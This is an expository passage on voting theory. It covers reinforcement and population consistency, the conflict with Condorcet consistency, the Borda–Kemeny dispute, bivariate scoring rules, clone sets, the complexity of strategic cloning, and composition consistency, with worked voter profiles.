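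Lederer's position-threshold rules give every voter a position relative to each alternative x. The position is 1 if the voter's whole interval lies at x or to its left, 0 if it all lies to the right of x, and otherwise a fixed weight between 0 and 1. The rule elects the left-most alternative whose average position reaches a fixed threshold. Suppose all weights and thresholds are ½ and three voters report 6 to 8 o'clock, only 7 o'clock, and 7 to 9 o'clock. The average position is 1/6 at 6 o'clock and 2/3 at 7 o'clock, so 7 o'clock wins. It is also the median of the six endpoints, counting the second voter's 7 as two endpoints.

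These rules satisfy reinforcement because positions add up across electorates as points do. If seven o'clock reaches its threshold in both groups and every earlier time falls short in both, the same is true after the groups merge. Using the median doesn't violate reinforcement here, as it does in majority judgment, because here the median is the outcome, and two groups with the same median keep it when they merge.

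Lederer proved that position-threshold rules are the only ones that satisfy reinforcement, anonymity, unanimity, a weakened form of continuity, and robustness. Robustness means that if a voter removes an endpoint from their interval, the winner either stays the same or moves from that endpoint to the new one. The proof follows Young's, with one count for each possible interval and one convex region for each alternative. The hyperplanes between neighbouring regions determine the weights and thresholds, and reinforcement makes the weights and thresholds the same for electorates of every size. Without reinforcement, a rule could use the median of the left endpoints for some numbers of voters and the median of the right endpoints for others, and still satisfy the other axioms.

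## Population consistency against the Condorcet winner

Scoring rules are population consistent, but every one of them sometimes fails to elect the Condorcet winner as the sole winner. In the 21-voter election from the first section, for example, Borda elected b although c beat each of its rivals. Young and Levenglick (1977) showed in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* that, with three or more alternatives, no voting rule that always elects the Condorcet winner is population consistent.

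The conflict comes from cycles. If an alternative beats every rival in each of two groups, its margins are positive in both and so in total, which makes it the Condorcet winner of the merged electorate. A rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner can therefore violate population consistency only if at least one of the groups has no Condorcet winner.

### A proof with nine voters

The shortest proof merges a group of six voters with a group of three.

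| | abc | bca | cab | bac | a against b | a against c | b against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4–2 | 2–4 | 4–2 |
| Group 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1–2 | 3–0 | 3–0 |
| Both together | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5–4 | 5–4 | 7–2 |

Suppose a rule always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Group 1 has a cycle and therefore no Condorcet winner, but the rule must still elect somebody. Suppose b is among the winners. In Group 2, b is the Condorcet winner, so the rule elects b there as well. Population consistency then requires b to be among the winners of the merged election. But a beats both rivals by five votes to four in the merged election, so the rule must elect a alone.

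If b is not among the winners in Group 1, then a or c is. If c is, we rename a to b, b to c and c to a. This leaves Group 1 unchanged, because abc becomes bca, bca becomes cab and cab becomes abc. Group 2 becomes two cba voters and one bca voter, so c wins Group 2 and b is the Condorcet winner of the merged electorate. If a wins Group 1, we apply the same renaming again, which gives Group 2 two acb voters and one cab voter. The argument doesn't assume that the rule is neutral, because we choose Group 2 according to which candidate the rule elects in Group 1.

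The same failure occurs in slightly larger groups without the three-way tie that Ranked Pairs, Schulze's rule and Kemeny's rule all declare in Group 1. Suppose that one group has 3 abc, 4 bca and 3 cab, and the other has 3 bac and 2 abc. In the first group, a beats b by 6 to 4, while b beats c and c beats a by 7 to 3 each. All three rules override the weakest of these victories and elect b alone. They also elect b in the second group, where it is the Condorcet winner. In the merged electorate, a beats both b and c by 8 to 7, so all three rules elect a.

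### How few voters are enough

Young and Levenglick's own construction starts from any profile without a Condorcet winner. Suppose it has n voters and the rule elects b, although a beats b by a margin of m. By population consistency, the rule also elects b in two copies of this profile. We then add n + m voters who rank b first and a second, and n voters who rank a first and b second, all with the other alternatives below in the same order. Among the added voters, b is the Condorcet winner and beats a by m. In the two copies, a beats b by 2m, so a is the Condorcet winner of the merged profile, although population consistency requires the rule to elect b. For the three-voter cycle, n = 3 and m = 1, which gives 6 + 7 = 13 voters.

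The nine-voter proof, which Brandt and colleagues credit to Keyvan Kardel, uses three voters in the second group instead of seven. Three are enough to make a beat c, because they turn c's lead of 4 to 2 into a defeat by 5 to 4. The first group needs two copies of the cycle. With one copy, a leads b by a single vote, so b's margin in the second group would have to be greater than zero but less than one, which is impossible.

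Brandt and colleagues also showed that nine is the smallest possible number of voters for three alternatives. They did this by finding a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner and is population consistent in every electorate of up to eight voters. The rule picks the maximin winners, whose worst majority margin is highest, and breaks ties with a list of points for the first and second place on each kind of ballot. They found the points by integer programming and checked the rule by computer. Although the rule treats the alternatives unequally and is unappealing for practical use, its existence proves that no argument with eight voters can work.

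The threshold is lower for stronger conditions. In a 2022 lecture, Hervé Moulin asked for the smallest number of voters. Brandt and colleagues then found the threshold of eight for reinforcement using a SAT solver, a program that searches for assignments satisfying a logical formula. The computer-generated proof refers to at least hundreds of profiles, but a readable proof exists for anonymous rules.

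If the rule must be neutral as well as anonymous, five voters are enough for a contradiction. With one abc voter and one bac voter, c cannot win. If it did, it would still win after adding a cab voter, who alone would elect c, but a is the Condorcet winner of the ballots abc, bac and cab. So a and b tie in the two-voter election by symmetry. All three alternatives tie in the cycle abc, bca, cab. Population consistency then requires a and b to tie in the five-voter election that combines the two, but a beats both rivals in that election by three votes to two.

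The preferences of these five voters also show directly that no scoring rule always elects the Condorcet winner alone. Alternatives a and b each have two first places, two second places and one last place, so every scoring rule gives them the same number of points.

### The dispute between Borda and Condorcet

Under Borda's rule, b wins in Group 2 and again after the merger. Each alternative scores 6 points in Group 1. In Group 2, b scores 5, a scores 4 and c scores 0, so the totals are 11 for b, 10 for a and 6 for c. Any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists must instead switch from b to a when the six voters of Group 1 join. Among those six, each alternative comes first twice, second twice and last twice. Followers of Borda and Condorcet disagree about whether such a balanced cycle should be able to change the winner.

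The mathematician Donald Saari (1999) developed a theory of all possible outcomes with three alternatives and concluded that the Condorcet winner is a seriously flawed standard. Risse (2005) sets out Saari's case in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* to reject it. The case begins with a simple majority vote. If 45 people support Sally and 40 support Bill, we can pair off 40 supporters of each, set these ties aside, and see that Sally is ahead by five. With more alternatives, Saari sets aside two kinds of tied group: a ballot together with its exact reverse, such as abc and cba, and a balanced cycle, such as abc, bca and cab, in which each alternative takes each position once. Setting aside Group 1 leaves only Group 2, and b wins.

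An example that Condorcet used against scoring rules looks different from this point of view. It has 81 voters: 30 abc, 1 acb, 29 bac, 10 bca, 10 cab and 1 cba. Alternative a is the Condorcet winner, but it beats b by only 41 to 40. Both have 11 last places, and b has 39 first places to a's 31, so b wins under every scoring rule that gives more points for each higher position. The ballots contain ten copies of the cycle abc, bca, cab and one copy of the opposite cycle acb, cba, bac. a's majority over b depends entirely on these 33 ballots, because the remaining voters are 28 bac and 20 abc.

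Risse replies that a cycle is balanced only if we count positions. If we count opinions about pairs, the cycle abc, bca, cab contains two votes for a over b and one for b over a. Removing Group 1 from the nine voters eliminates four votes for a over b but only two for b over a. Condorcet's followers can accept removing abc and cba together, because each side of every pair loses one vote. On their view, the three majorities in a cycle contradict one another, but each is still evidence about its own pair. When Group 2 joins and outvotes the majority for c over a, the contradiction disappears and the evidence for a over b remains.

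There is no such evidence under Borda's rule, because it counts how far apart a voter places two alternatives. In the merged electorate, five voters put a directly above b. Of the four who prefer b, two put b directly above a, and the two bca voters put c in between. Each step is worth one point, so b gains 2 + 4 = 6 points on a from the voters who prefer b, while a gains 5 on b from the others. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Risse quotes, defended this count as a rough measure of how strongly voters prefer one alternative to another.

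A follower of Condorcet can answer that c's position is weak evidence of how much anyone prefers b to a. If c withdraws, a beats b by five votes to four under Borda's rule too, although c was losing to both. Each side can therefore accuse the other of letting something irrelevant decide between a and b, since the result can depend on a group of voters whose ballots are perfectly symmetric under Condorcet's rules, and on an alternative that has no chance of winning under Borda's.

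Saari also objects that pairwise methods ignore the fact that voters have coherent rankings. Three voters with the rankings abc, bca and cab produce majorities of 2 to 1 for a over b, b over c and c over a. Two voters who each preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, together with a third who had the three opposite preferences, would produce the same counts. Risse answers that this is a problem for anyone who simply combines majority decisions, but not for Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking with the most support in pairwise votes.

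The statistical argument for Kemeny's rule does not settle the matter either. It concerns the most likely ranking, but if voters judge pairs only slightly better than chance, the single alternative most likely to be best is the Borda winner. Risse concludes that both rules are reasonable and that neither side has an argument the other must accept.

Reinforcement doesn't settle the dispute either, because it implies the disputed premise. Under an anonymous and neutral rule, all alternatives tie in a balanced cycle, so reinforcement requires, as Saari does, that adding the cycle to another electorate leave the winners unchanged. Someone who finds the merging of districts compelling has a reason to accept this requirement, but there is an equally good reason to reject reinforcement for winners if one thinks that cycles contain evidence.

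### Rankings as outcomes

The theorem assumes that a rule returns winning alternatives. Brandl and colleagues showed that rules that return lotteries can avoid its conclusion, and Young and Levenglick showed the same for rules that return rankings. For rankings, reinforcement applies only if the two groups share a whole winning ranking.

For Group 1, Kemeny's rule returns three rankings, tied for the fewest disagreements: abc, bca and cab. For Group 2 it returns only bac. Alternative b comes first in one of Group 1's rankings and in Group 2's, but the groups have no ranking in common, so reinforcement for rankings does not apply and the rule can return abc for the merged electorate. If Group 2 had returned bca, the groups would have shared that ranking and Kemeny's rule would have kept it. But Group 2 could have returned bca only if more of its voters preferred c to a than a to c, and then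 a could not have become the Condorcet winner after the merger.

This solution suits a committee that needs a complete ranking. It helps little in an election to a single office, where b still wins in both groups and loses overall. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) separates the two requirements by defining "reinforcement at the top", which applies whenever two electorates share a first-placed alternative. The nine-voter argument shows that Kemeny's rule fails this version.

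Young and Levenglick proved that Kemeny's rule is the only rule returning rankings that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement and a Condorcet condition with two parts:

- If a majority prefers x to y, no winning ranking places y directly above x.
- If x and y are tied in their pairwise comparison and stand next to each other in a winning ranking, swapping them gives another winning ranking.

Kemeny's rule meets both parts because swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes only one pairwise comparison. If the majority disagrees with their order, the swap reduces the number of disagreements, and if the two are tied, the number stays the same.

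The cycle abc, bca, cab shows how the axioms work in the other direction. Suppose a rule that satisfies them returns bac for this cycle, and add one voter with the ranking bac. By the first part of the condition, bac is the only outcome for that voter alone, so reinforcement makes it the only outcome for all four voters. But a ties with both b and c among these four, so by the second part abc must win as well. The rule therefore cannot return bac for the cycle or, by neutrality, acb or cba. Since it must return something, it returns abc, bca and cab, as Kemeny's rule does. For three alternatives, Young and Levenglick build every other case from a few simple profiles like this one. For more alternatives, they use hyperplanes to separate the regions where different rankings win, as in the proof for scoring rules.

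Both parts of the Condorcet condition matter. Lederer (2024), in *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, notes that authors often misstate the theorem by requiring only that the Condorcet winner come first. A rule that breaks ties among Kemeny's rankings with a second system of points could meet that weaker requirement and still satisfy neutrality and reinforcement. For example, if one voter ranks the candidates acb and another ranks them bac, Kemeny's rule returns abc, acb and bac, while breaking the tie by Borda scores would leave only abc.

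Without a Condorcet condition, quite different rules can satisfy neutrality and reinforcement. In 1959 John Kemeny proposed two ways to find a consensus ranking and left the choice between them open. The median ranking, now called Kemeny's rule, minimises the total number of disagreements with the voters, while the mean ranking minimises the sum of the squares of each voter's number of disagreements. Suppose three voters submit the ranking abc and two submit bca. The ranking abc has no disagreements with the first three ballots and two with each of the others, so its total is 4 and its sum of squares is 8. The ranking bac has one disagreement with every ballot, so both sums are 5. The median is therefore abc and the mean is bac, although a majority ranks a first.

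Young and Levenglick prefer the median because the mean can fail to put the Condorcet winner first. The mean still satisfies reinforcement, because sums of squares also add up across electorates. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* shows that the mean is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement, continuity and a condition on profiles containing just two different rankings.

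### One family for Borda and Kemeny

Lederer places Kemeny's rule and the scoring rules in a single family, the bivariate scoring rules. These rules give points to ordered pairs of alternatives. If a ballot has x in position i and y in a lower position j, the pair "x above y" gets s(i, j) ≥ 0 points and "y above x" gets −s(i, j). A ranking's score is the sum over all its pairs and all ballots, and the ranking with the highest score wins. If every s(i, j) is 1, this is Kemeny's rule. If s(i, j) is the difference between the points for positions i and j, it is a scoring rule. For Borda's rule, s(i, j) = j − i.

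The dispute about cycles can now be put in one equation. In the cycle abc, bca, cab, the pair "a above b" receives

s(1, 2) + s(2, 3) − s(1, 3).

The first two terms come from the abc and cab ballots, and the third from bca. If the sum is zero, the cycle has no effect on the comparison. Lederer proves that a bivariate rule is a scoring rule exactly when the sum is zero for every three positions. Kemeny's rule gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the cycle counts in favour of a over b.

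Other rules lie between Kemeny's and Borda's. Suppose that the gap between neighbouring positions is worth 1 point and the gap between first and third is worth t. For the nine voters, "a above b" then scores 5 − 2 − 2t = 3 − 2t. Kemeny's rule has t = 1 and puts a first, while Borda's has t = 2 and puts b first. For b to reach the top, t must be at least 1.5, which means the gap between a voter's first and third choices must count at least one and a half times as much as the gap between the first and second. Of these rules, only Kemeny's ranks the Condorcet winner first at every profile that has one.

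Lederer characterises the whole family by anonymity, neutrality, continuity, reinforcement, a weak form of faithfulness and local agenda consistency. The last condition concerns elections where the ballots rank all alternatives but the rule has to order only some of them. If a block of alternatives appears consecutively in a winning ranking, its order must also win when only those alternatives are to be ordered. Otherwise, reordering the block could improve the full ranking.

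Strengthening this condition leads to one side of the dispute or the other. If the order must carry over to every subset, including alternatives that are not neighbours, only scoring rules remain. If the order may depend only on how voters rank the alternatives in question, only Kemeny's rule remains. In Lederer's example, 3 voters rank abcd, 2 rank bcda and 2 rank cdab, and the rule must order a, b and c. On the full ballots, Borda gives c 13 points, b 12 and a 11, so the order is cba. Striking d from the ballots changes the scores to 8 for a, 7 for b and 6 for c and reverses the order, although every voter ranks d below c. Kemeny's rule returns abc in both cases. But if only a and c are to be ordered, it puts c above a, because four of the seven voters prefer c. No bivariate scoring rule avoids both kinds of reversal.

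## Clone sets and independence of clones

Independence of clones applies to elections with the same voters but different alternatives, and only when every voter ranks the added or removed alternative close to the same other alternative.

### What counts as a clone

A clone set is a non-empty set K of alternatives such that no voter ranks an alternative outside K between two members of K. The members of K therefore form a block on every ballot, though the block's position and the order within it can vary between ballots. Every set containing just one alternative is trivially a clone set, and so is the set of all alternatives.

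Whether candidates are clones depends only on the ballots. Suppose two moderates, a communist and a fascist stand for election, and every voter ranks both extremists below both moderates. The communist and the fascist are then clones, although they agree on almost nothing. Clones need not be equally popular either. If every voter prefers the corrected version of a draft to the original, and nobody ranks another draft between them, the two versions are clones.

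Two almost identical alternatives are not clones if even one voter ranks another alternative between them. Delemazure therefore considers exact clones unlikely in large political elections.

### Clones and the majority relation

Components are a similar idea for majority comparisons. With an odd number of voters, so that no pair ties, a component of the majority relation is a set of alternatives such that each alternative outside the set either beats all of them or loses to all of them. In 1996, Gilbert Laffond, Jean Lainé and Jean-François Laslier defined components for both majority relations and profiles. Their components of a profile are exactly Tideman's clone sets, but Berker and colleagues point out that some later authors had only the majority version in mind and described components as a looser notion than clones.

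Every clone set is a component. A voter who ranks an outsider above one clone ranks it above all of them, so the outsider has the same majority margin against each clone.

A component need not be a clone set. Take three voters with ballots abc, bac and acb. Alternative a beats c by 3 to 0 and b beats c by 2 to 1, so {a, b} is a component. It is not a clone set, because the third voter ranks c between a and b. The set {b, c} is also a component, since a beats both, but no two alternatives in this profile are clones. Whenever the majority comparisons form a ranking, as they do here, any two neighbours in that ranking form a component, even if many voters rank them far apart. A condition on all components would therefore restrict a rule in far more elections than a condition on clone sets alone.

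### The two conditions

Tideman stated independence of clones in 1987, and T. M. Zavist and Tideman gave it a more precise wording in 1989. Let K be a clone set in profile R with at least two members, but not all the alternatives, and let a be one of its members. Write R − a for the profile that results when we strike a from every ballot. A rule f is independent of clones if, in every such case:

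1. K contains a winner at R if and only if K without a contains a winner at R − a.
2. Every alternative b outside K wins at R if and only if it wins at R − a.

We can apply the conditions repeatedly to remove all the clones but one, or in reverse to add clones. If both elections have a single winner, the second condition implies the first. When a clone wins at R, no outsider does, so no outsider wins at R − a and the winner there must also be a clone. The first condition adds something only when clones and outsiders tie.

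Neither condition determines which clone should win. A party can therefore nominate as many candidates as it likes without affecting its chances, as long as voters rank its candidates together and the party doesn't care which of them is elected.

Some authors use "cloning consistency" to mean independence of clones, but *Cloning in Elections* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2014) describes a different condition that Laslier introduced under this name in 2000. This condition requires all clones to win whenever one of them does, which is of little use to voters who must choose between clearly distinct options.

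A rule can violate independence of clones in three ways. Adding clones can make their set lose an election it would have won, make it win one it would have lost, or change which candidate outside the set wins.

### Splitting the vote

In the following profile, a₁ and a₂ are clones. If we delete a₂ and rename a₁ to a, we get the twelve-voter election from the first section.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
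|---|---|
| 3 | a₁ a₂ b c |
| 2 | a₂ a₁ b c |
| 4 | b c a₂ a₁ |
| 3 | c a₂ a₁ b |

Under plurality, b wins because a₁ and a₂ split the vote, but a₁ wins if a₂ withdraws. This violates both conditions because removing a₂ changes whether a member of the clone set wins and whether b, which is outside the set, wins.

IRV elects a₁ in both elections. With all four alternatives, a₂ drops out first and its two ballots pass to a₁, which then has five. The rest of the count is the same as in the election without a₂.

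The same thing happens with any clone set. Clones stand next to each other on every ballot, so when IRV eliminates one while another survives, all its ballots pass to other clones. The surviving clones together therefore hold exactly the first places that a single representative of the set would hold.

Now suppose that IRV eliminates an outsider. The outsider has no more first places than any surviving clone, and so no more than the clones have together. It would therefore also be eliminated if the set contained only one clone. The set is eliminated only when its last clone is, and that clone then holds all the set's first places. The outsiders and the set as a whole therefore drop out in the same order, however many clones there are.

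This argument assumes that the rule removes one alternative at a time. In the ten-voter election from the first section (4 abc, 3 bca, 3 cba), b and c are clones with three first places each. The version of IRV that removes both at once elects a, but if c withdraws, b beats a by six to four, so that version is not independent of clones.

Two-round runoff also fails independence of clones, even though it elects the same winner as IRV when there are three candidates. Elkind and colleagues give an example with 17 voters: 8 cabd, 3 abdc, 3 badc and 3 dabc. c reaches the final with eight first places but loses to any opponent, because the other nine voters rank it last. If c has a clone and its eight supporters divide evenly, the two clones have four first places each, while a, b and d have three each. Both clones reach the final, so one of them wins.

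Real elections seldom provide the ballots needed to identify vote splitting. Berker and colleagues illustrate vote splitting with the 1934 race for governor of Oregon. Charles Martin, a Democrat, won with 116,677 votes, although two Republicans together received 61% of the votes for the three men. Peter Zimmerman, a Republican who ran as an independent, received 95,519, and Joe Dunne, the official Republican candidate, received 86,923.

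However, these totals contain only first choices. Zimmerman and Dunne were clones only if no voter ranked Martin between them, and some voters may have done so. *The Oregon Commonwealth Federation* (Herzig, 1963) describes Zimmerman as a progressive who was endorsed by the State Federation of Labor and understood to be the candidate of the Grange, the state's largest farm organisation. Martin campaigned as a supporter of Roosevelt's New Deal. A union member who voted for Zimmerman could easily have preferred Martin to Dunne.

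We can still work out what vote splitting would have required. Zimmerman would have beaten Martin head to head if at least 62% of Dunne's voters preferred Zimmerman to Martin. Dunne would have beaten Martin if at least 66% of Zimmerman's voters preferred Dunne to Martin. Party loyalty makes the first figure plausible, while Zimmerman's labour support makes the second more doubtful. Nobody recorded voters' second choices, so we can't confirm either.

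### How scoring rules reward clones

Clones can also help each other. Elkind and colleagues imagine a website that asks visitors to vote for their two favourite cameras. Sixty per cent rank Sony first, Nikon second and Kodak third, and the rest rank them in the reverse order. Nikon wins because everybody votes for it. If the list contains two similar Sony models, the first group votes for both of them, and a Sony camera wins with 60%, against 40% each for Nikon and Kodak.

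Under Borda's rule a single clone can reverse a majority decision. In an example from Goto (2026), in *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance*, two voters have the ballot xy and three have yx, so y wins by three points to two. Now every voter inserts a clone x′ directly below x:

| Number of voters | Ranking | Points for x | Points for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | x x′ y | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | y x x′ | 1 | 2 |
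| Total | | 7 | 6 |

Alternative x now wins, although three of the five voters still prefer y. The clone doubles the distance between x and y on the ballots that favour x, but not on those that favour y. Elkind and colleagues show that if x trails y by s points and n voters prefer x to y, then s/n extra clones, rounded up, are enough for x to catch up, provided that everybody ranks them directly below x. Even if 99 of 100 voters prefer y, 98 extra clones produce a tie and one more makes x win.

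The effect is different when voters disagree about which clone is best. Suppose the number of voters is even and they order the clones so evenly that all the clones have the same score. Each extra clone then raises that score by half a point per voter, while a rival gains one point from every voter who ranks it above the clones. The clones therefore gain on the rivals they beat head to head and lose ground to those that beat them. In the last example, x would gain nothing from such clones, because a majority prefers y.

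Under Borda's rule, cloning one alternative can also change which of two others wins. Elkind and colleagues consider three voters with the ranking acbd and one with dcba. Alternative a wins with 9 points to c's 8. If three clones replace b, c wins with 16 points to a's 15, however the voters order the clones. Every voter ranks the clones below c, so c gains two points on all four ballots, while a gains two points on only three because the fourth voter ranks it last.

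Under anti-plurality, cloning an alternative helps it because the clones share the last places, as c and its twin did in the first section. The twin helps there however the voters order the two, because at least one of them gets no more than two of the five last places, while b has three. More generally, if n voters rank an alternative last, adding n clones guarantees that at least one member of the set is never last. Even an alternative that every voter ranks last can therefore tie for first if it has enough clones.

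No scoring rule of the usual kind avoids all these problems. If one voter ranks x above y and another ranks y above x, the two alternatives tie under any scoring rule. Suppose both voters insert x′ directly below x. Then x has a first and a second place, while y has a first and a last place. Independence of clones requires the tie between y and the clone set to remain, so second place must earn the same score as last place. For three alternatives, this leaves only plurality and the rule under which all alternatives always tie.

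Goto extended this argument to any number of alternatives. Apart from the rule that ties everything, plurality is the only scoring rule that preserves the choice among the original alternatives whenever all voters place the clone directly below the original. It does so because such a clone receives no first places. Plurality still fails independence of clones because a clone can take first places from the original when some voters rank it higher, as a₂ does from a₁ in the twelve-voter profile.

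No scoring rule that never gives more points for a lower position is independent of clones, except the rule that always ties all the candidates. These scoring rules behave best when electorates merge, so population consistency and composition consistency favor different rules.

### Why chains of majorities withstand clones

Among the well-known rules that Tideman examined in 1987, only IRV was independent of clones. He designed Ranked Pairs to be independent of clones while always electing the Condorcet winner, and it succeeds apart from a problem with ties. Schulze's rule and Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit's Split Cycle meet the criterion without that exception.

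Schulze's rule compares chains of majority margins, where a chain is as strong as its smallest margin. Suppose a chain between two outsiders enters a clone set from u and later leaves it for v. We can replace everything between u and v with any single clone. The margins on the steps into and out of the set stay the same, so the new chain is at least as strong as the original. One clone is therefore enough to preserve the strength of the strongest chains between outsiders.

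The same shortcut works for chains that begin or end at a clone. An outsider's strongest chain to one clone is as strong as its strongest chain to any other clone, and adding clones does not change this strength. All comparisons that involve an outsider therefore stay the same, which proves the second condition.

For the first condition, suppose that no outsider beats any of the clones. A clone then wins if no other clone beats it. Schulze proved that his comparison of chains never produces a cycle, so at least one clone is unbeaten. In the twelve-voter profile, both clones beat b and c, because the strongest chains from the clones to b and c have strength 4 and the strongest chains back have strength 2. Clone a₂ beats a₁ directly by 9 votes to 3, while the strongest chain from a₁ to a₂ has only strength 2, so a₂ wins.

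Split Cycle discards the weakest majority victory in every cycle, all at once, and elects every alternative that has no remaining defeats. In the twelve-voter profile, it discards c's victories over both clones. The remaining victories are those of a₂ over a₁, both clones over b, and b over c, so a₂ wins here too.

A victory of x over y survives under Split Cycle exactly when its margin is greater than the strength of every chain leading from y back to x. Given the shortcut through a single clone, the number of clones therefore does not affect which victories survive between outsiders, or between an outsider and the clone set. The surviving victories cannot form a cycle, because the rule removes the weakest victory in every cycle, so at least one clone is not defeated by any other clone.

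### How maximin, Copeland and Kemeny fail

The maximin rule, also known as minimax, compares alternatives by their worst majority margins. It ignores whether an alternative that loses to another also beats it indirectly through a chain of majority wins, so clones can make each other lose. Suppose five voters prefer a to b and four prefer b to a, so a wins. Now suppose three clones replace a, and three voters rank them a₁a₂a₃, three a₂a₃a₁ and three a₃a₁a₂. Each clone beats b by five to four but loses to another clone by six to three. Every clone's worst margin is −3 and b's is −1, so the rule elects b, even though b loses to every clone.

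Copeland's rule gives an alternative one point for each rival it beats and subtracts one for each rival that beats it, so the result can depend on the number of clones. In the twelve-voter election without a₂, each alternative has one win and one defeat, so all three tie. After a₂ joins, c beats two clones instead of one, and b loses to two. The scores are 1 for a₂ and c, and −1 for a₁ and b, so b no longer wins. Adding the clone puts c ahead of b, although no voter has changed their opinion of either.

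Kemeny's rule also counts a comparison once for every clone. Take the original twelve voters, 5 abc, 4 bca and 3 cab, and replace c by three versions that all voters rank in the same order. With C standing for this block, the two leading rankings have the following numbers of disagreements with the ballots:

| | Pair a, b | Pair b, c | Pair a, c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 4 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
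| bca | 8 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| abC | 4 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 7 = 21 | 34 |
| bCa | 8 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 32 |

Kemeny's rule elects a when there is one version of c, but b when there are three. To rank a first, the rule must override the majority that prefers c to a, and each additional version of c increases the number of disagreements with voters' pairwise preferences that this creates. Overriding the majority that prefers a to b creates as many disagreements as before, because neither a nor b has clones.

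In each of these failures, the original alternatives keep all their margins against one another. Cloning changes the number of victories, defeats or disagreements that a rule adds up, or the defeats among the clones. Schulze's rule and Split Cycle instead depend on the strongest chain available, and extra clones do not create a stronger chain involving an outsider.

### How easily someone can compute a successful cloning

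Elkind and colleagues consider a campaign manager who wants a particular candidate to win. The manager chooses which candidates to clone and how many times, and the voters then decide how to order the clones within each block. The manager succeeds if the favourite or one of its clones wins, possibly in a tie.

The order of the clones matters a great deal, so Elkind and colleagues distinguish cloning that succeeds for at least one order from cloning that succeeds for every order. They also ask how hard it is to find a successful cloning that uses the fewest extra clones. The next table shows which candidates a manager can turn from losers into winners. In the last column, "easy" means an algorithm can always find the answer in time that grows only moderately with the size of the election.

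| Rule | Winnable for some order of the clones | Winnable for every order | Cheapest cloning that works for some order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Anyone with a first place | Nobody | Easy |
| Anti-plurality | Anyone | Anyone | Easy |
| Two-round runoff | Anyone with two first places, and some with one | Nobody | Easy |
| Maximin | Anyone not Pareto-dominated | Nobody | Easy |
| Borda | Anyone not Pareto-dominated | Only partly known | Easy |
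| Copeland, odd number of voters | Anyone in the uncovered set | Anyone in the uncovered set | NP-hard |
| Voting for k favourites, k ≥ 2 | NP-hard to decide | NP-hard to decide | NP-hard |

Under plurality, if the favourite has s first places and a rival has t, the manager creates t/s versions of the rival, rounded up, and hopes that the rival's supporters divide evenly among them. In the original twelve-voter election, c has three first places, a has five and b has four, so two versions each of a and b are enough for c to share first place.

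The uncovered set in the table contains every candidate x for which no rival beats both x and everyone whom x beats. A Condorcet winner is the only member of this set when one exists, so under Copeland's rule a manager can exploit clones only in elections with a majority cycle. Clones can be exploited in far more elections under Borda's rule, where it can suffice that each rival is ranked below the candidate by at least one voter.

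A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. NP-hardness gives Copeland's rule little protection, because the difficulty lies in finding the smallest number of clones. A manager with an unlimited supply can create many clones of the favourite, and then even more of each candidate whom the favourite beats. For rules under which voters name two or more favourites, the problem is NP-hard even when clones are free. But NP-hardness describes only the worst case, and a successful cloning may be obvious in a given election.

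Under Borda's rule, finding a cloning within a budget becomes NP-hard if some candidates are impossible to clone and others are expensive. This is because the manager can no longer rely on clones of the favourite and has to find the right combination of other candidates to clone.

Some columns depend on voters ranking the clones in a favourable order, which a manager can rarely control. This is not a serious obstacle under plurality, because if voters order the clones at random, enough clones of each stronger rival make it almost certain that none of them gets more than one first place. It is a serious obstacle under maximin, because the clones must form a cycle in which nearly all voters agree on each step, and random ballots almost never produce one. In a million simulated elections with five voters and 20 clones, Elkind and colleagues found only one success. With seven voters they found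 none, even with 50 clones.

How practical this is depends on how easily someone can produce clones. It is hard to recruit a politician whom every voter ranks next to an existing one, although people do try to split an opponent's vote. Elkind and colleagues cite a 2010 *New York Times* report about a Republican operative who recruited drifters and homeless people to run as Green Party candidates and admitted that they might take votes from the Democrats. Producing clones is easier for parties that may nominate several candidates. Berker and colleagues mention votes on the best language model, where it is easier still because a developer can enter a second version of a model after a little extra training.

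## Composition consistency: the best clone from the best set

Independence of clones leaves open which member of a winning clone set is elected. For example, in the twelve-voter election with two versions of a, IRV elects a₁ and Schulze's rule elects a₂. Composition consistency requires the rule to elect the clone it would elect if only the clones were standing.

Laffond, Lainé and Laslier introduced composition consistency in *Composition-consistent tournament solutions and social choice functions* (1996). According to Berker and colleagues, the three seem not to have known of Tideman's earlier work, and for years researchers studied his condition and theirs largely separately.

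### Choosing a set, then a member

A decomposition D of a profile R divides the alternatives into clone sets so that each alternative belongs to exactly one of them. It yields several smaller profiles:

- The summary R_D treats each clone set as a single alternative. Each voter's ballot determines a ranking of the sets, because the members of a set always stand together.
- The restriction R|K keeps only the members of one clone set K and strikes everything else from the ballots.

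A rule f is composition consistent if, for every profile R and every decomposition D of R,

f(R) = ⋃ f(R|K), where K runs over all the sets in f(R_D).

The rule must therefore give the same result as an election among the clone sets followed by an election inside each winning set. All voters take part in both stages, including those who rank a winning set last.

The ballots of the twelve-voter election are 3 a₁a₂bc, 2 a₂a₁bc, 4 bca₂a₁ and 3 ca₂a₁b. If A stands for the clone set {a₁, a₂}, the summary is 5 Abc, 4 bcA and 3 cAb. The restriction to A has 3 ballots a₁a₂ and 9 ballots a₂a₁. A composition-consistent rule that elects A in the summary and follows the majority between two alternatives must elect a₂.

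Composition consistency implies independence of clones. Let K be a clone set with at least two members, and let a be one of them. Decompose R into K and one single-member set for each outsider. If we remove a from the ballots, K still has at least one member, so the summary changes only in the name of that set. The rule therefore elects the same sets before and after the removal. Each set that wins the summary contributes at least one winner, because the rule must elect somebody inside it. So removing a changes neither whether K contains a winner nor which outsiders win.

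Composition consistency also implies that outsiders cannot influence the choice between clones. If K wins, its winning members are f(R|K), and the profile R|K contains no information about anyone outside K. Independence of clones does not imply this, because it concerns only the addition and removal of clones.

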